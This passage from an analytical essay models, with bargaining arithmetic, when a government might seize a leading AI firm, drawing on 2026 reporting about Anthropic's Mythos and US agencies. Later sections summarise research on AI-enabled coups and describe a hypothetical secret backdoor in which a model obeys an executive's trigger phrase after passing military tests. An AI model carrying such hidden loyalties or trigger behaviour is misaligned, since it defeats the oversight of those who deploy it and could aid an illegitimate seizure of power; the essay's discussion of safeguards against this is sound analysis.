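Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made nearly the opposite prediction in 2025, warning that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of their report, lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters.

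Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove the need for their cooperation. A leader could replace these people with AI systems that are loyal only to the leader. Someone could train a model to serve them secretly while it appeared to serve everyone else. Or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking or weapons design, for themselves.

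Aschenbrenner also feared that the head of a private laboratory might become able to overthrow the US government, and he saw a government project as the remedy. Such a project might prevent a private coup, but it would also put the strongest models under a single chain of command, which is one of the conditions that would help a president or general stage a coup.

Others doubt that either would happen. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* calls it plausible that AI will become essential to military competition, but argues that a government takeover need not follow. The United States bought bombers from Boeing during the Second World War without taking over the company. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect powerful AI to spread slowly because organisations take years to change how they work. If they are right, competitors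 and regulators would have time to respond before one firm's lead became decisive.

Adam Thierer observes in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control or public ownership. Such calls came to little with personal computers but succeeded with nuclear weapons. The forecasts therefore depend a good deal on whether AI turns out to be more like personal computers or nuclear weapons.

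### When a threat to seize the firm becomes credible

The earlier Nash example can be extended to include seizure. V is still the total value of cooperation between the firm and the state. Let s be the share of that value that survives a takeover, and c the takeover's cost to the state in lawsuits, disruption and frightened investors. Seizing the firm is then worth this much to the state:

sV − c

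Suppose 60% of the value survives a seizure and the seizure costs 100. The ordinary outside options are still 30 for the firm and 20 for the state. If V is 100, the state would lose 40 by seizing the firm, so the threat is not credible and the firm gets 55 as before.

If the firm's AI becomes decisive and V rises to 1,000, seizure is worth 500 to the state. If seizure leaves the firm with nothing, the no-deal outcome is now 500 for the state and 0 for the firm. The state and the firm split the remaining 500 evenly, so the firm gets 250. It would get 505 if the state could not seize it.

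| Value of cooperation (V) | Share that survives (s) | Value of seizure to the state | Firm gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | −40 | 55 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 500 | 250 | 750 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 505 | 495 |

In the last row, so many staff leave, taking their tacit knowledge with them, that only a tenth of the value survives. Seizure is then worth less to the state than its ordinary outside option of 20, so the threat is again not credible. But at a V of 1,000, the threat stays credible until s falls below 0.12, so losing half the value would not protect the firm.

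The threat becomes credible when V passes 200. The costs of a takeover in this example do not grow with the firm's value, so a valuable enough firm becomes worth taking, much as oil fields did when prices rose. The firm still gains from building a decisive model, because its payoff rises from 55 to 250, but its share of the total falls from 55% to 25%.

American law would reduce this effect because it generally requires compensation for a seizure. If a court ordered the government to pay the firm 200, seizure would be worth 300 to the state and 200 to the firm. The firm would then get 450 in a negotiated deal instead of 250. If the payment were 255, the firm would do as well as if seizure were impossible. A firm in a country without reliable courts has no such protection.

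These figures also depend on which version of bargaining theory is used. If outside options matter only when they beat the negotiated split, as Muthoo's house sale example suggests, two equally patient parties would divide the 1,000 evenly. Threatening a seizure worth 500 would then gain the state nothing. The threat would start to matter only above a V of 1,000, and would never matter if less than half of the value survived a seizure. Key staff who threatened to leave would therefore protect the firm much more effectively than the table suggests.

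### How far ahead the leading firm is

A firm's bargaining power at home depends on its lead over domestic rivals, even though the country gets most of the military benefit from being ahead of foreign ones. Suppose three American developers are all well ahead of China but close to each other. The state could work with a rival whose model is worth 900 and get half of that value, 450. That option would reduce the leading firm's payoff from 505 to 290, even without any threat of seizure.

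Competition therefore leaves the firm almost as badly off as a credible threat of seizure would, and the state avoids the legal costs and resignations of a takeover. A government with several good suppliers has little reason to seize one of them. Aschenbrenner's forecast is more plausible if one firm gets far ahead, or if officials decide that none of the private firms can protect its models from foreign spies.

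The leads that AI developers visibly held in 2026 were short. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that the leading developer could change every month, "maybe every week", as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He claimed that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Michael had reason to praise Anthropic's competitors because he had led the Pentagon's side of its dispute with the company. But his department had found substitutes for most of its work.

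Officials in Washington thought China might be about six months behind in developing the most powerful models, according to the Russian technology site SecurityLab (2026). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make a lead harder to protect. A government that seizes the leading laboratory can restrict access to that firm's weights, but it cannot recall a Chinese model already downloaded around the world.

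A short lead greatly reduces the value of seizing a firm. Suppose a two-year lead would be worth 1,000, spread evenly over that time. A six-month lead would be worth 250, and seizing the firm would gain the state only 50. If the takeover stopped work for three of those six months, the remaining lead would be worth 125, and the state would lose 25 overall.

The value might not be spread so evenly, though. Aschenbrenner argues that a few months' lead could be decisive in a war, for example if it let one side disable the other's weapons. A lead could also grow if AI took over more of the research. If that made progress four times faster, a competitor six months behind would lack advances that used to take two years. Short leads in 2026 are therefore reassuring about that year's models, but less so about what happens after a firm automates its research.

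### What officials know about a model

The state must act on what it believes a model is worth. Suppose officials think V might be either 100 or 1,000 and have to decide before finding out which. Seizure is then better than their ordinary outside option if they think the chance of the higher value is above one in nine. A frightening rumour could be enough to persuade them, although a politician who fears the embarrassment of seizing an ordinary company would want better odds.

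In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An American official later said that Warner had misunderstood. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), the agency was testing its own internal networks in a controlled exercise. By then the remark had led to widespread speculation about what the model could do.

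A firm can influence these beliefs in either direction. Publicizing a model's power attracts agencies that want to use it, and one administration official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to do this, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). But the same publicity gives other officials a reason to restrict the model. Agencies asked Anthropic for Mythos in April, and in June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using its successor.

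A firm that wanted to avoid attention could keep its best model to itself and use it to speed up its own research. If the government still believed V was 100, it would accept 45, and the firm could keep as much as 955 of the real 1,000. The secrecy would be hard to sustain because employees talk, competitors notice a sudden improvement, and a model that earns nothing from customers still needs expensive chips. Early government testing and whistleblower protection would make it even harder, so the state has a reason to want both even if it never intends to seize a firm.

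### The agencies that wanted Mythos

Anthropic did not release the first version, Mythos Preview, to the public. In April 2026 it gave about 40 organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk a month earlier. Yet the NSA, which the Pentagon oversees, was already using the model, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). One source said other parts of the department were using it too.

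An administration official told Axios that all the intelligence agencies used Anthropic and that every other agency except the Pentagon wanted to. The official said the Department of Energy worries about Chinese attacks on the electricity grid and does not much care about the dispute over autonomous weapons. The Treasury wanted Mythos to look for flaws in its software, according to Bloomberg reporting in the Miami Herald.

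In April, the White House budget office emailed six departments to say it was setting up safeguards so that they could use Mythos. Gizmodo's *White House Is Reportedly Ready to Drop Its Anthropic Beef* lists them as Defense, Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State. The email didn't promise access to any of them or give a date. Later that month, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation, Axios reported in *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026).

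| Agency | Why it wanted Mythos | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | To test American networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones | Mythos Preview by April, and permission to keep testing Mythos in August |
| CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency | To help protect banks, power plants and other vital services | Nothing in April, then full access to Mythos Preview in June |
| Treasury | To find its own software flaws and protect the financial system | A promise in April of more information |
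| Energy | To protect the electricity grid | Indirect help at most, as far as public reports show |

CISA's long wait for Anthropic's Mythos model is surprising, because the agency's main job is defending civilian networks. In April it was not on Anthropic's access list, although the company had briefed it on the model's capabilities, according to *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). A week after CISA got access, it still had no clear guidance from the White House, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Anthropic's control over the list gave it some say over which parts of the government got the model first.

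### What each side obtained

Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relays a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. Such an arrangement gives a state some of the firm's practical knowledge as well as access to its AI, without a takeover, but the engineers can leave if the relationship breaks down.

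The White House also tried to influence who else could use Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected when Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120 organisations. They believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic denied that capacity was a constraint. After weeks of work with the government and industry, it expanded the programme to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The government's objection probably delayed the expansion but did not reduce it.

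In return, Anthropic seems to have won a version of one limit that Hegseth had refused. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cites a New York Times report that the two sides were finalising a contract that would bar the model from processing Americans' data. The contract reportedly left out the "any lawful use" clause. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved the arrangement, and the White House wanted to use it as a template for other companies.

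Anthropic owed much of this leverage to a hardware shortage. According to the same report, the intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run the latest models from OpenAI and others, whereas Mythos could run on older ones. This supposedly made Mythos the only quick option for the NSA's classified networks. The White House had approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to congressional approval. Once those chips arrive, the agency will have more suppliers to choose from, and Anthropic may find it harder to keep the same terms.

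Anthropic did not get the supply-chain designation removed, and Hegseth remained hostile. At the end of April he told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

The government also damaged its own access. After the June export order, the NSA told some analysts they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One, though the agency may have been able to keep using earlier versions. A state that acts against a firm its own agencies rely on bears some of the harm itself, which raises c in the seizure formula.

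### Dependence on one supplier

Officials who wanted to remove Anthropic's products from military systems repeatedly encountered people who needed them. In mid-July the Air Force told large contractors to take them out of weapons and command software by 1 September, but a month later it told the contractors to leave everything in place for the time being, according to SecurityLab. A recently departed senior official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

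For most other work, the Pentagon found replacements. Vincent reports that by 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified systems off Anthropic's models and expected to finish that month. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever happened with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind. The Pentagon still depended mainly on Mythos, and mainly for hacking, so a firm can be hard to replace in just one field.

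The military is also slow to use what it buys. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government computers could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official also complained that they could not build agents on the Pentagon's AI platform or connect it to an email inbox, although the department was already training some sailors to build agents. This is one person's experience, but it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A model that could in principle be worth 1,000 to the state might be worth only 100 until the state changes its working practices, and seizing the developer would not speed up that change.

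Mythos is therefore only partial evidence about a decisive model. It was outstanding at one task, and agencies could get it by negotiating, so they had little need to take over the firm. The seizure formula predicts the same behaviour whenever V is low. The case suggests that parts of a government will value a model very differently, and that a firm shut out by one department can bargain with the others.

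### Public shares in AI companies

A government can also claim part of the value of AI without taking over a firm. On 5 June 2026, President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund to which it would donate shares, while Anthropic stayed out of the plan. By July, Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

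In the example with a V of 1,000, donating 5% of its shares would cost the firm about 25 of its 505, while a credible threat of seizure would cost it 255. The firm would therefore be much better off donating the shares if that made seizure politically impossible. If every leading company had to give the same percentage, none would fall behind the others by doing so.

A 5% public stake in an AI firm would give the public some of the profits, but normally little say over how the firm runs. That might satisfy a government that was mostly worried about jobs and inequality. It would do much less for one that feared losing a war, because that government would want to decide who could use the firm's model and for what.

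### Whom the models obey

Control of a decisive model may depend more on whose instructions it follows than on who owns it. If a developer has trained its model to refuse certain military tasks, a government that seizes the weights gets less than it expected, which lowers s. The value of s is higher if officials can easily retrain the model. A government may not know whether the model will refuse these tasks, or how easily it can be retrained, until after the takeover.

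The model could also obey someone in secret, and this is the situation in which a firm could outgrow its government. Suppose a chief executive has had the model trained to follow their orders whenever it receives a particular phrase. The military tests the model, finds nothing wrong and installs it in its command systems. The executive now has power over those systems that no contract grants, and might be able to greatly raise c, the government's cost of seizing the firm. If c rose from 100 to 600, a seizure that had been worth 500 to the government would be worth nothing.

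Bargaining theory also treats the state as a single party acting in the country's interests, and a coup breaks that assumption. At an s of 0.1, seizing the firm in the example would gain the country nothing. But a president who took the surviving 100 for personal use and bore only a tenth of the cost would gain 90. Resignations that deter an ordinary government might not deter such a president, particularly if the remaining models were enough to keep the president in power.

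An AI firm's refusal to allow certain uses can hinder a legitimate government, but it would also hinder someone planning a coup. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and both would be useful in a coup. The Pentagon's position is that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. That is reasonable while courts and legislatures can enforce the law, but it offers little protection against a leader who has stopped obeying them, because a model that accepts every use its operator calls lawful would also accept that leader's orders.

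Davidson and his colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, letting outside experts check them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. Checking for hidden loyalties requires both sides to cooperate, because the developer holds the training records and the government controls the classified systems where a hidden loyalty would matter most. Using several suppliers would help even if the checks failed, because a developer who had corrupted one model would not control them all. The Pentagon adopted that policy for a different reason, so that no single developer could hold it back.
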